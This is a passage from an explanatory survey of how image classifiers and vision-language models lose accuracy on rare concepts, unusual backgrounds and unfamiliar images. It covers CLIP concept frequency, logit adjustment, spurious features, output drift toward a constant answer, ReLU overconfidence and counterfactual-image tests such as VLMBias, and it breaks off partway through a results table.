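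Each row below the second has about ten times as many images as the row above it, and accuracy rises by a roughly similar amount each time. Udandarao and colleagues call this a log-linear relation. If n is the number of pairs that show a concept, then

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(n),

where a and b depend on the model and its training set. For CC-12M, accuracy rises by 31.5 points over three tenfold steps, so b is about 10.5. A concept with 50 pairs needs 450 more to gain those 10.5 points, then another 4,500 to gain them again. For LAION-400M, b is only about 6.2, and gaining ten points takes roughly 41 times as many pairs.

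The line is only an approximate fit. For LAION-400M, accuracy rises by 9.4 points over the last step and 4.2 over the one before it. With the two smaller datasets, accuracy sometimes dips for the most frequent concepts. The researchers attribute these dips to broad categories and to words with several meanings, such as "watch" and "bear".

The top row is odd because it shows a model recognising half the pictures of concepts it has supposedly never seen. One reason is that the count misses some images, as Udandarao and colleagues acknowledge. Another may be that a model can work out a rare concept from related ones, or from the words in its name.

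Frequency might also reflect similarity to the test data, since a common concept is more likely to have training images that closely resemble the test images. The researchers therefore examined a model trained without the 50 million images most similar to the test data. Its accuracy was much lower, but the log-linear relation remained. It also remained for models trained on 30 million synthetic images with a different mix of concepts. Neither check changes the number of images of one concept while keeping everything else the same, so the checks cannot fully separate rarity from difficulty. Many rare concepts are bird species or aircraft variants that would be hard to tell apart at any frequency.

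### Let It Wag!

Over two-thirds of the concepts hardly appear in the training sets. Udandarao and colleagues chose 290 of the least frequent for a test set called "Let It Wag!". It has about 130,000 photographs, divided evenly among the concepts, which include eggnog, the letter opener, Cassin's finch and the Airbus A310. The median concept has only 97.5 matching image-text pairs in LAION-400M. The researchers removed duplicates, checked the labels by hand, and collected only photographs posted after January 2023 to reduce overlap with training data.

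All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on these photographs than on ImageNet. The paper's text reports drops of up to 20 points, but its full results include several above 30. The table shows six of the models. ViT-B, L, H and bigG are networks listed from smallest to largest, and DataComp and DFN are web datasets filtered more strictly than LAION.

| Network | Training set | ImageNet | "Let It Wag!" | Gap (points) |
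| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 72.7% | 46.6% | 26.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 75.3% | 51.0% | 24.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 79.2% | 63.0% | 16.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 66.6% | 41.8% | 24.8 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 80.1% | 63.5% | 16.6 |
| ViT-H/14 | DFN | 83.4% | 71.9% | 11.5 |

Going from 400 million to two billion LAION pairs improves ViT-L/14 by only 4.4 points on rare concepts. Replacing LAION-2B with DataComp improves it by 12 points, about as much as keeping LAION-2B and using a much larger network. Evening out how often concepts appear in the data also seems to help. Udandarao and colleagues cite MetaCLIP as a dataset built this way, and a ViT-L/14 trained on its 400-million-pair version scores 52.8% on "Let It Wag!", higher than the same network trained on LAION-2B.

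### Why common classes win close calls

Classifiers do worse on rare objects because they have fewer examples from which to learn what the objects look like, and because their learned prior favours common classes, as in the earlier example of dogs and foxes. For a classifier with a fixed list of labels, the effect of that prior in logits is easy to calculate.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs of mallards and 10 of smews, a smaller duck. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate for its training distribution, Bayes' rule gives the logit for class y as

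logit = ln P(x|y) + ln P(y) + a constant,

where P(x|y) is how likely the image is if it shows that class, P(y) is the class's share of the training set, and the constant is the same for every class. The two classes' frequencies therefore give "mallard" a head start of ln(1,000/10) = ln(100), or about 4.6 logits. A blurred duck that fits a smew 20 times better than a mallard adds only ln(20), about 3.0, to the smew's side, so the classifier labels it a mallard. Real datasets can be more unequal. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) describes a competition dataset with 6,472 images of one species and five of another, which is a head start of about 7.2 logits.

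Logit adjustment removes some or all of this advantage by subtracting a multiple of the log class frequency:

adjusted logit = logit − τ × ln P(y).

*Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) derives the version with τ = 1 from Bayes' rule. Subtracting ln P(y) leaves the evidence from the image and makes all classes equally likely beforehand. Smaller values of τ remove only part of the head start. For the ducks, this gives:

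| τ | Evidence needed for "smew" to win | Probability of "smew" when the evidence favours it 20 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | More than 100 to 1 | 16.7% |
| 0.5 | More than 10 to 1 | 66.7% |
| 1 | More than 1 to 1 | 95.2% |

This increases errors on the common class. If mallards outnumber smews by 100 to 1 where the classifier is used, five out of six ducks with this much evidence of being smews are mallards, and full adjustment labels them all as smews. The correction makes sense if smews are more common in use than in training, or if missing one is worse than mislabelling a mallard. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023), which credits the method to Menon and colleagues, says it is consistent with minimising balanced error, the average of all classes' error rates, with rare and common classes weighted equally.

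*How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) measured the trade-off on small photographs of 100 classes of object. The most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest. The study combined its own augmentation method with logit adjustment, with sampling every class equally often, or with both.

| Correction | Common classes | Middle classes | Rare classes | All classes |
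| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal sampling | 64.3% | 49.7% | 18.2% | 45.8% |
| Logit adjustment | 62.4% | 48.8% | 26.1% | 47.2% |
| Both | 48.7% | 51.0% | 31.4% | 45.0% |

Compared with equal sampling, logit adjustment raised accuracy on rare classes by 7.9 points and lowered it on common classes by 1.9. Combining the two methods corrected for the same imbalance twice. Compared with logit adjustment alone, the combination raised accuracy on rare classes by another 5.3 points but lowered it on common classes by 13.7.

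Even at its best, this correction left rare classes far behind, because subtracting a number from a logit adds no information about what a class looks like. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that logit adjustment assumes each class looks the same in training and in use. If a training set has ten photographs of smews and all show males in winter, the classifier's estimate of P(x|y) will be poor for females, however P(y) is adjusted.

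The counted frequencies may also differ from the prior the network learned. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates that prior by averaging the network's predicted probability for each class, then corrects for it instead of the counted frequencies. On a long-tailed version of ImageNet, this raised the accuracy of six existing methods by 0.2 to 1.5 points.

Correcting for concept frequency is less direct in CLIP. Its training captions are free text, so there are no class counts to subtract, and its loss compares matching and mismatched image-caption pairs instead of predicting a class. The correction would first require an estimate of how often each concept appears in the training data, like the one Udandarao and colleagues made.

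### CounterAnimal: a polar bear on grass

Common concepts can appear in rare combinations, such as a polar bear on grass. Udandarao and colleagues counted concepts one at a time, so their frequencies do not cover such combinations. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a test set for these combinations, called CounterAnimal, in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*.

*Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?* presents a set of animal photographs grouped by background. The researchers downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations. They removed poor images and those where the animal was mostly hidden or did not fill most of the picture, then labelled each remaining background by hand as one of 14 types, such as snow, water or grass. Next, they ran a small CLIP model, a ViT-B/32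 trained on LAION-400M, with all 1,000 ImageNet class names as possible answers. If its accuracy on an animal varied by more than 5% between backgrounds, they kept the photographs with the highest-accuracy background and those with the lowest-accuracy one. The project page calls these groups "common" and "counter" respectively. The final set covers 45 animals, with 7,174 common photographs and 5,926 counter ones.

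| Animal | Common background | Accuracy | Counter background | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.6% | Grass | 70.9% |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.7% | Sky | 55.5% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.8% | Tree | 41.8% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.9% | Hand | 17.0% |

Across all 45 animals, this model's accuracy fell from 67.1% to 37.0%. Some of that drop occurred because the researchers used the same model's mistakes to choose the groups, so results for other models are more informative.

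| Network | Training set | Common | Counter | Drop (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 72.9% | 48.7% | 24.2 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |

The pattern resembles the one for rare concepts. Five times more data from the same source hardly changes the drop, while a much larger network or cleaner data cuts it substantially. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger dataset can contain the same biases as a smaller one. They also prove that if captions and backgrounds are linked strongly enough, a simplified linear version of CLIP learns to match the background to the caption, much as models with ordinary training do on Waterbirds.

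Wang and colleagues conclude that networks trained on ImageNet are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP. ConvNeXt-L, one of the strongest, drops by only 7.7 points, but ResNet-50 drops by 15.4, about as much as CLIP's ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B. The comparison also favours the ImageNet networks, because the researchers chose the groups based on CLIP's errors and used the label list the ImageNet networks were trained on.

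The background may not cause all of these errors, because an animal's pose can change with its surroundings. A flamingo against the sky is usually flying, with its neck stretched out, and a vulture in a tree has its wings folded. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) masked everything except the animal, but the gap between the groups barely changed for two strong CLIP models, staying at about 10% for one and 6% for the other. The study concludes that a spurious background cannot be the only cause.

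*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) hides regions of each image to see which ones affect CLIP's answer, and attributes the errors on CounterAnimal mainly to viewpoint, the size of the animal and confusion between similar classes. The paper also introduces COVAR, a test set that varies these factors for each object, and uses it to compare 18 versions of CLIP. So CounterAnimal is good evidence that accuracy falls on unusual photographs, but weaker evidence that CLIP labels animals by their backgrounds.

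### A bird feeder without a bird

A more direct test is to remove the object and keep the cue. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) did this with real photographs in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. A bird feeder is visible in about 15% of ImageNet's training images of hummingbirds, and part of one appears in another 15%. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled photographs of feeders with no hummingbird as "hummingbird". They even gave this label to some photographs of bees on a feeder, although "bee" is one of ImageNet's classes.

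To find such cues, the researchers split each class's logit into a constant and a sum of contributions, each from a different pattern in the feature vector:

logit = constant + α₁ + α₂ + ….

For each pattern, a person looked at the five training images where it contributed most and an image generated to increase its contribution. If these mainly showed something other than the class, the person marked the pattern as spurious. Checking all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours, and 322 spurious patterns in 233 classes remained after a second person's review. They included graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus leaves for koalas.

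Ordinary test accuracy can miss this kind of error, because a test set drawn from the same source as ImageNet may contain few or no feeders without hummingbirds. To test for it, Neuhaus and colleagues made Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 photographs for each of 100 cues, all showing the cue without the class object. They score a model by how well its probability for the class separates these photographs from test photographs of the class, measured as AUROC. They kept only photographs that fooled at least two of four classifiers, so the scores are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often the error occurs in everyday use.

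ConvNeXt-L scored 80.3% when trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and 91.0% when first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with separate labels for some of the cues, including bird feeders and eucalyptus. A version first trained with CLIP on two billion web images scored 87.9%. This suggests that a label for the cue itself can help more than a very large number of extra images, though the two training methods also differ in other ways.

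The researchers also propose a fix that needs no retraining. It sets the contribution of each known spurious pattern to zero whenever that contribution is positive, so a feeder can no longer raise the score for "hummingbird". For the network they used to find the patterns, this raised the AUROC from 63.0% to 76.3% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6 points. The AUROC rose by 11.3 points for a similar network, but by at most 2.5 points for the others in their main comparison.

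Models can also make errors when a familiar cue is missing. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) found that CLIP's accuracy on baby pacifiers fell by 69.1% when there was no baby in the picture. In *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), Moayeri, Wang and colleagues sorted the images in 357 ImageNet classes by how strongly they showed known cues, such as water for otters. All 89 models they tested were less accurate on the images with the weakest cues. Very different models tended to have problems with the same classes, which the researchers take as evidence that the training data matters far more than the training method.

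### Small objects and corners

People usually photograph an object from close up and put it in the middle. In ImageNet, the labelled object fills about half of the picture on average and is seldom in a corner. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, tested what happens when this changes. They cut out the rectangle around each object, filled the hole with generated background, and pasted the object back at three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner. Some images kept their own background, and others got one from a different image. ResNet-50, which was 76.1% accurate on the original photographs, gave these results:

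| Share of the picture covered by the object | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 65.9% | 64.2% | 46.6% | 46.6% |
| 14% | 56.5% | 52.5% | 28.4% | 27.4% |
| 6% | 38.6% | 32.5% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

An object's size matters much more than its position, and the background matters more when the object is small. A random background reduces the network's correct answers by 29% for centred objects that cover a quarter of the picture, and by 77% for the smallest objects. This is the same effect as with unclear birds in Waterbirds, since a smaller object gives weaker evidence. However, some of the errors may come from the editing, because the pasted rectangles look unnatural.

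Web-scale pretraining did not help with the hardest images. A ViT-Base model pretrained with CLIP and then trained further on ImageNet correctly labelled 81.9% of the original photographs, but only 7.2% of the smallest centred objects on random backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained with stronger augmentation (more random alterations to its training images) correctly labelled 80.3% of the original photographs, but only 4.5% of the smallest objects placed in corners on random backgrounds.

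### Does scale close the gap?

Training on images of other things seems to help a model recognise a rare concept. The best evidence comes from comparing models on concepts with similar counts. A ViT-B/16 trained on CC-3M is 17.2% accurate on concepts that appear in 10 to 100 of its training pairs, while the same design trained on LAION-400M is 57.1% accurate on concepts with that many pairs. The concepts differ between the two datasets, but those that appear so seldom among 400 million pairs are presumably rarer overall, which should make the task harder. The log-linear relation describes differences between concepts within one training set, so it does not imply that adding pictures of a rare concept is the only way to improve accuracy on it.

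Larger networks narrow the gaps further. Among high-capacity CLIP models, Udandarao and colleagues found that each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with about 1.6 points on "Let It Wag!". *From What to How* (2025) also reports that larger CLIP models are better at telling real members of a class from images that show only a spurious cue. The cues tested included 50 from Neuhaus and colleagues. CLIP handled such cues better than ordinary linear classifiers, but was worse with ambiguous names, such as "crane", and with text inside images.

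The opposing case is that collecting more of the web leaves rare concepts just as rare relative to common ones. A sample ten times larger has about ten times as many mallards and ten times as many smews, so the ratio between them stays at 100 to 1. Udandarao and colleagues found that concept frequencies were strongly correlated (0.63 to 0.97) between datasets that differed greatly in size and in how their makers had selected images. Moayeri and colleagues make the same argument about cues, since most additional photographs of otters will also show them in water.

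Combining animals with backgrounds, sizes and positions makes the tail of rare cases even longer. CounterAnimal's 45 animals and 14 backgrounds allow 630 pairs, and adding the three sizes and two positions used by Fatima and colleagues makes 3,780 combinations. Even if the web has many photographs of dung beetles, few will show a small one on a hand in the corner of the frame.

The size of the remaining gap also depends on how it is measured. In the CounterAnimal table, accuracy drops by 9.4 to 24.2 points, depending on the model, but every model is wrong about 1.9 times as often on counter photographs as on common ones. On "Let It Wag!", the six listed models are wrong 1.7 to 2.0 times as often as on ImageNet. Better models make fewer mistakes on both kinds of image, but their error rate on unusual images remains about twice as high. Wang and colleagues, however, report that larger networks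 and cleaner data still help after adjusting for each model's accuracy on common photographs.

The fall in absolute errors matters most to someone with a picture of a rare finch, because a model that is right 72% of the time is much more useful than one that is right 42% of the time. The ratio matters more in deciding whether a model still needs a way to flag unfamiliar images, since the remaining errors are still concentrated on the images that the training data covered least. Users often cannot find out which images those are. Udandarao and colleagues found that models trained on the private datasets of OpenAI and Google also did worse on "Let It Wag!", but they could count concepts only in datasets open to inspection.

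## Images pushed away from the training data: the drift to an average answer

Accuracy falls on unusual images, such as photographs of rare finches and of polar bears on grass. To see how a network's output changes as an image gradually becomes less familiar, researchers can rotate the image or add noise in steps. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues trained networks on upright handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and on clear photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle from CIFAR-10. They then rotated images of the digit 6 by increasing angles and added increasing amounts of noise to photographs of cars. As the images moved further from the training data, the average output moved closer to one fixed answer rather than becoming erratic.

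That answer was close to the optimal constant solution, which is the output that gives the lowest average training loss if the network must use it for every image. With cross-entropy, this solution is the class frequencies, as in the earlier example of dogs and foxes. Suppose three classes make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the training images. Predicting those percentages for every image gives an average loss of 0.80. Predicting equal probabilities gives 1.10, and predicting 98% for the most common class and 1% for each of the others gives 1.40.

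For a network trained with squared error to predict a number, such as a person's age, the optimal constant solution is the average age in the training set. Some networks also predict a spread around that number to express their uncertainty. For these, the optimal constant solution is the average and spread of all the training ages.

The average output over many images can look undecided even when the model is confident about each one. This would happen if the model gave each of the ten labels to a tenth of the noisy car images, with complete confidence every time. The wider tests by Kang and colleagues avoid this problem because they measure each output's distance from the constant solution before averaging.

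### Eight datasets

These tests used eight training datasets, one of them text.

| Training data | What differs in the test data |
| --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Artificial corruptions of increasing strength |
| ImageNet photographs of 200 classes | Artistic renditions, and separately sketches |
| Product pictures of furniture | Ordinary photographs, clip art and artworks |
| Living things in 17 classes | The same classes, but different subclasses |
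| Non-living things in 26 classes | The same classes, but different subclasses |
| Faces, with age to predict | Blur |
| Skin lesions, with a number to predict | Patients from other countries |
| Amazon reviews | Other reviewers |

In all of these tests, the correct answer is still one the model could give, so they measure performance under covariate shift. They do not include objects from classes outside the model's label set.

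Kang and colleagues measured how far a test set was from the training data by training a simple classifier to tell the two apart, using features from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The score is the average probability that the classifier assigns to "test set" for the test images. A score of 0.5 means the two sets are indistinguishable, and 1 means the classifier separates them perfectly. They acknowledge that the score is flawed, because a test set of only Dalmatians would score high against a training set of all dog breeds, even though the training set contains plenty of Dalmatians.

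For classifiers, they measured the distance between an output and the constant solution by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

distance = Σ pₖ × ln(pₖ / fₖ),

where pₖ is the network's probability for class k and fₖ is that class's training frequency. It is zero when the two match. As a test set's score rose, this distance shrank, and the trend was fairly consistent across datasets and loss functions.

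No transformer, the kind of network behind the ViT models above, was tested on images. All the image models were convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, and the only transformer classified the Amazon reviews. For those reviews, the researchers kept only the test examples it misclassified, and this selection may itself have favoured low-confidence outputs.

CIFAR-10 also has the same number of images in every class, so its class frequencies match the uniform output that softmax gives when all the logits shrink to zero. Results on balanced classes therefore cannot distinguish a drift to the class frequencies from a loss of signal. The networks that predict a spread are better evidence of drift, because their predicted spread grew, whereas shrinking outputs would have made it smaller.

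### How the features fade

Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and adds its bias terms, which are the same for every image. Kang and colleagues propose that the signal from an unfamiliar image shrinks as it passes through the layers, until almost only the bias terms are left.

An unfamiliar image loses signal because a layer's weights respond mainly to a few of the many possible patterns in its input. Suppose a layer receives three numbers but responds only to the first two. A familiar image arrives as (3, 4, 0) and an unfamiliar one as (0.6, 0.8, 4.9). Both inputs have a norm of about 5, but the first two numbers alone have a norm of 5 for the familiar image and 1 for the unfamiliar one. These losses multiply across layers. If each of five layers passes on 70% as much signal for an unfamiliar image as for a familiar one, the unfamiliar image's final signal is about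 17% as strong as the familiar one's.

The researchers checked each step on the digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. As rotation or noise increased, a smaller share of the features lay in the directions the weights respond to most, and the signal in the later layers weakened. They also calculated the network's output with the signal at a late layer set to zero, leaving only the bias terms, and found that it closely matched the optimal constant solution. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs showed the same trends on sketches and artistic renditions.

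Their theory covers simpler networks with two classes. It shows that training can leave each layer of a deep, wide network responding to little more than one direction. If an image's features do not align with that direction in even one layer, the output is very small. The final bias depends only on the training images that are hardest for the network to classify. It approximates the constant solution if those images have the same class mix as the whole training set, which is not guaranteed. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves a related result for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Under an assumption about how the model weighs its examples, it gives the same prediction for all very distant inputs.

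The three classes from before show how fading affects a label. In this example, classes A, B and C have frequencies of 70%, 20% and 10%. The last layer's biases equal the logarithms of these frequencies, and the picture adds 4 logits of evidence for C, the rarest class.

| Signal remaining | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Distance from the constant solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
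| 100% | 11.0% | 3.1% | 85.8% | 1.58 |
| 50% | 42.7% | 12.2% | 45.1% | 0.41 |
| 25% | 59.7% | 17.1% | 23.2% | 0.07 |
| 0% | 70.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 0 |

A overtakes C when the signal drops below about 49%, although nothing in the picture looks like A. The highest of the three probabilities falls from 86% to 44% at that point, then rises to 70% as the signal keeps dropping. So when some classes are more common than others, the least familiar images do not always get the least confident answers. Logit adjustment, which subtracts the log class frequencies from the logits, would make the classes equally probable at zero signal.

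An unusual background may weaken the signal too. *Feature contamination* (2024) argues that training often produces features that respond to an object and its usual background together. A new background lowers the feature's response even when the object is in plain view. This may also help explain the errors on waterbirds in forests, where the background directly supports the wrong label.

However, Müller and Hein (2025) argue in *Mahalanobis++* that unfamiliar images do not always produce smaller features, and that an earlier report of this pattern relied mostly on simple networks trained for a very long time. They do find small features for some artificial images, such as plain black ones.

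### The proof that confidence grows

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a theorem that seems to contradict the drift. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and many image networks apply it after most layers. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Inside each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

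Take an image and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number α. The input moves along a straight line, and because the regions are finite in number and a straight line cannot re-enter one it has left, the input eventually reaches a region where it stays. From then on, the logit for class k is

logitₖ = α × sₖ + cₖ,

where sₖ and cₖ no longer change. The class with the largest s pulls ahead of the others without limit, and its probability approaches 1. With values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for s, and 0, 1 and 2 for c, the first class gets 66.5% at α = 10 and 99.99% at α = 50. The theorem holds for almost every starting image, provided that no two classes have identical weights within a region, which would be very unusual in a trained network.

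Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. But their experiments show that the problem doesn't require enormous numbers. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, multiplying random noise by about 8 was typically enough to produce a confidence of 99.9%. After the researchers clipped the pixels back to the permitted range, 99.9% of these images still got a confidence above 95%.

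They also measured the same network's average confidence on inputs they had not scaled up.

| Test images | Average confidence |
| --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% |
| Smoothed noise | 82.5% |
| House numbers | 80.0% |
| Photographs of 100 other classes | 76.4% |

The network's confidence is lower on unfamiliar images, which agrees with Kang and colleagues, but it falls only a small part of the way toward the constant solution, which would be 10% for each class. Training the network to give equal probabilities for noise lowered its confidence on noise to 10.0%, but its confidence on the photographs of other classes fell only to 76.1%.

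In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the two results. They expect the output to drift to a constant when inputs consist of many numbers, as images do, normalisation layers keep the features within limits, and the output passes through softmax. If a network has few inputs, no normalisation and an unrestricted number as its output, they expect that output to grow without limit. For example, a ReLU network that has learned to square numbers between −3 and 3 continues in a straight line beyond that range, so at 6 it gives about 27 instead of 36.

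This explanation works better for networks that predict numbers than for classifiers. Softmax keeps a classifier's probabilities between 0 and 1, but that range still allows the probability of 1 that the theorem predicts. Kang and colleagues also found similar trends in networks without normalisation, so normalisation is not essential.

An input to a classifier can move away from the training data in size or in pattern. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every pixel value doubles the output of every layer. Hein and colleagues keep the pattern fixed and let the size grow, so the logits grow too. Kang and colleagues cap the size in their theory and consider patterns that the weights respond to less. Rotating a digit changes its pattern, because it rearranges the bright pixels without making them brighter. Real photographs have limited pixel values, so the drift to an average answer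 better describes how classifiers respond to them, but the clipped noise shows that classifiers can still be extremely confident within those limits.

Rocha and colleagues consider the drift the more dangerous failure in one respect, because a plausible middling answer raises less suspicion than an absurd one. This applies most to networks that output a single number. If a network gives the average age for every unfamiliar face, the user cannot tell from the output that anything is wrong, whereas the confidence of a classifier with balanced classes at least drops.

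### Images that do not drift

Kang and colleagues themselves found that adversarial images are an exception. To make one, an attacker calculates how each pixel affects the loss, then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. When the researchers did this to handwritten digits, the altered digits were easy to distinguish from the training images, but the network's outputs for them were further from the constant solution than for ordinary digits. The features were also larger in every layer. One possible reason is that the attack pushes features towards the directions the weights respond to.

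The other exception did not involve an attacker and occurred in a network that predicted age from photographs of faces. When the researchers blurred the faces, the network drifted towards the constant solution. But when they added impulse noise, which scatters isolated extreme pixels over the picture, its features grew and it predicted higher ages. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

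So an image can be far from the training data and still contain something the network responds to strongly. The aeroplane in the first section was such an image, and its straight edges led the network to give "truck" a probability of 0.992.

Objects outside a model's label list may also produce less uniform outputs than rotated digits do. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) tested ImageNet models on microscope images and on rangoli, decorative patterns from South Asia. The models spread each kind of image over many unrelated labels, and their internal activity varied more from image to image than it did for cats or cars. The varying activity is some evidence against a drift toward one average answer. The scattered labels alone are compatible with a drift, because tiny differences decide the top label when all the probabilities are nearly equal.

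### Missing features, not new ones

If unfamiliar objects produce weaker features, their largest logit should usually be low, so a low value can serve as a warning. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that detectors based on this value work mainly because familiar features are missing, not because they respond to what is new about the object. A network trained on cats and dogs has no feature for an elephant's trunk, so it can only represent the trunk as a lack of cat and dog features.

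Researchers trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many of its features were strongly active for each image. The average was about ten for images of those six classes and about six for images of the other four.

A different background could also weaken the features, so they ran a second experiment on photographs with outlines of the objects. They trained a network on eight classes, including dogs and trains, and heavily blurred the object in each test photograph while leaving the background sharp. Any feature whose response changed must depend at least partly on the object. They then looked at photographs from seven new classes, such as cats and buses. In the photograph with the lowest top score, the features that depended on the object contributed about 7.5 logits less than they did on average for the predicted class. Features that the object normally activates and that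 raise the class's score accounted for 6.2 of those logits.

Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions.

| Prediction | Comparison | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The largest logit beats a distance measured over all features | Largest logit against distance, on CIFAR-10 | 88.3% against 59.7% |
| Hiding a familiar object makes it look new | Familiar objects sharp against blurred | 67.1% against 54.0% |
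| Training on extra classes helps detection | 80 extra classes against none | 88.6% against 75.7% |

The first prediction has not held up well. It concerns the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's feature vector is from each class average, allowing for how much the features normally vary. Over 44 ImageNet models, Müller and Hein report a lower (better) average FPR@95 for this distance (42.5%) than for the largest logit (49.0%). Whole feature vectors can therefore contain useful evidence that the largest logit does not capture. This result weakens the prediction more than the hypothesis, which concerns why the largest logit works at all.

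The third result is useful in practice because extra classes give a network more features, and so more ways for a new object to fall short of expectation.

The hypothesis also implies that the detector will miss some unknown objects. If a familiar dog stands beside an unknown animal, the dog activates all the usual features, the largest logit stays high, and the detector accepts the picture. An unknown object that closely resembles a known class causes the same problem by itself. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which networks confuse such objects with familiar ones at high confidence. The network's output is therefore least likely to drift to the constant solution for near-OOD objects.

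### Making caution the constant answer

The constant solution depends on what the network learns to predict, so a developer can choose a task whose constant solution is cautious. Kang and colleagues did this by training the network to predict rewards instead of class probabilities. A correct label earns +1, a wrong label −4, and abstaining 0. The network predicts the reward for each label and for abstaining, and the system takes the option with the highest prediction.

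With ten equally common classes, any fixed label is right for one image in ten. Its average reward is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5,

while abstaining always earns 0. If an image's signal fades completely, the network predicts −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so the system abstains. It can do so well before that point. Suppose the predicted reward for the correct label falls in a straight line from +1 at full signal to −3.5 at none. It drops below zero once the signal falls under 78%.

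An ordinary classifier that always outputs its most probable label has no such default. If it had to make the same prediction for every image, its best option would be the class frequencies in the training data, so it still picks a label when an image gives it no useful information.

On CIFAR-10, the furniture pictures and the two datasets with new subclasses, the reward-predicting system abstained more often as the images became less familiar, while the ordinary classifier almost never abstained. Both earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward-predicting system's advantage widened as the shift grew. It also came fairly close to an upper limit, which was the reward earned by a second classifier. The researchers had corrected that classifier's probabilities using the unfamiliar test images and given it the best abstention threshold for these rewards.

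The method beats the ordinary classifier by a large margin partly because that classifier had no rule for abstaining. With these rewards, a label is worth giving only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. The natural comparison is therefore with an ordinary classifier that abstains when its confidence is below 80%, without any correction from the unfamiliar images. Kang and colleagues did not include one, and they say that their method is probably not better than the best existing ones.

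The default also depends on the class frequencies. If 90% of the training images belonged to one class, always choosing its label would earn 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = +0.5 on average. This is better than abstaining, so the system would drift towards the common label. Increasing the penalty for a wrong label from 4 to more than 9 would make abstention the default again, but the system would also abstain more often on familiar images. No penalty would help with an adversarial digit or the noisy faces, because their features grow instead of fading.

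## Five-legged dogs: when expectation overrides what the image shows

A blurred or noisy image gives a network little evidence, which helps explain why its output drifts towards an average answer. But models also give the expected answer when the image is sharp and its subject is among the most common in their training data. When asked how many legs a dog has in a photograph that clearly shows five, many models answer "four". Such a photograph is a counterfactual image, meaning an image of a familiar subject edited to contradict expectations.

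The models in these tests are vision-language models (VLMs), which relate images to text. CLIP is also a VLM, but the models tested here answer questions in words. In a typical design, a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and a language model takes those lists and the question and writes the answer. Developers often train the language model on text alone before connecting it to images, so it may have learned from sentences rather than photographs that dogs have four legs.

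### One leg too many

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLMBias, a test with 1,392 images on seven topics. For the animal images, a language model listed 100 well-known species, and the image generator Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each one from the side and then added a leg. The researchers threw out unclear pictures and kept 91 animals: 68 mammals with five legs and 23 birds with three. They also altered car and shoe logos, but when asked for an Audi with five rings, the generator often drew the usual four.

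They used code to draw the images for the other topics. The flags have an extra or missing star or stripe, the chess sets have a missing or replaced piece, and the game boards have an extra or missing row or column. In half of the optical illusions, the textbook answer is wrong. For example, two circles that are equal in the well-known version are drawn at different sizes. The last topic is a grid of dots or tally marks in which one cell breaks the pattern.

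The questions are neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal." Many earlier tests put a misleading statement in the question, so a wrong answer could have come from the wording.

Five models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about 66 unmodified images correctly. On the test images, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the wrong answer the researchers had predicted.

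| Topic | Correct | Predicted wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Animals | 2.12% | 94.14% |
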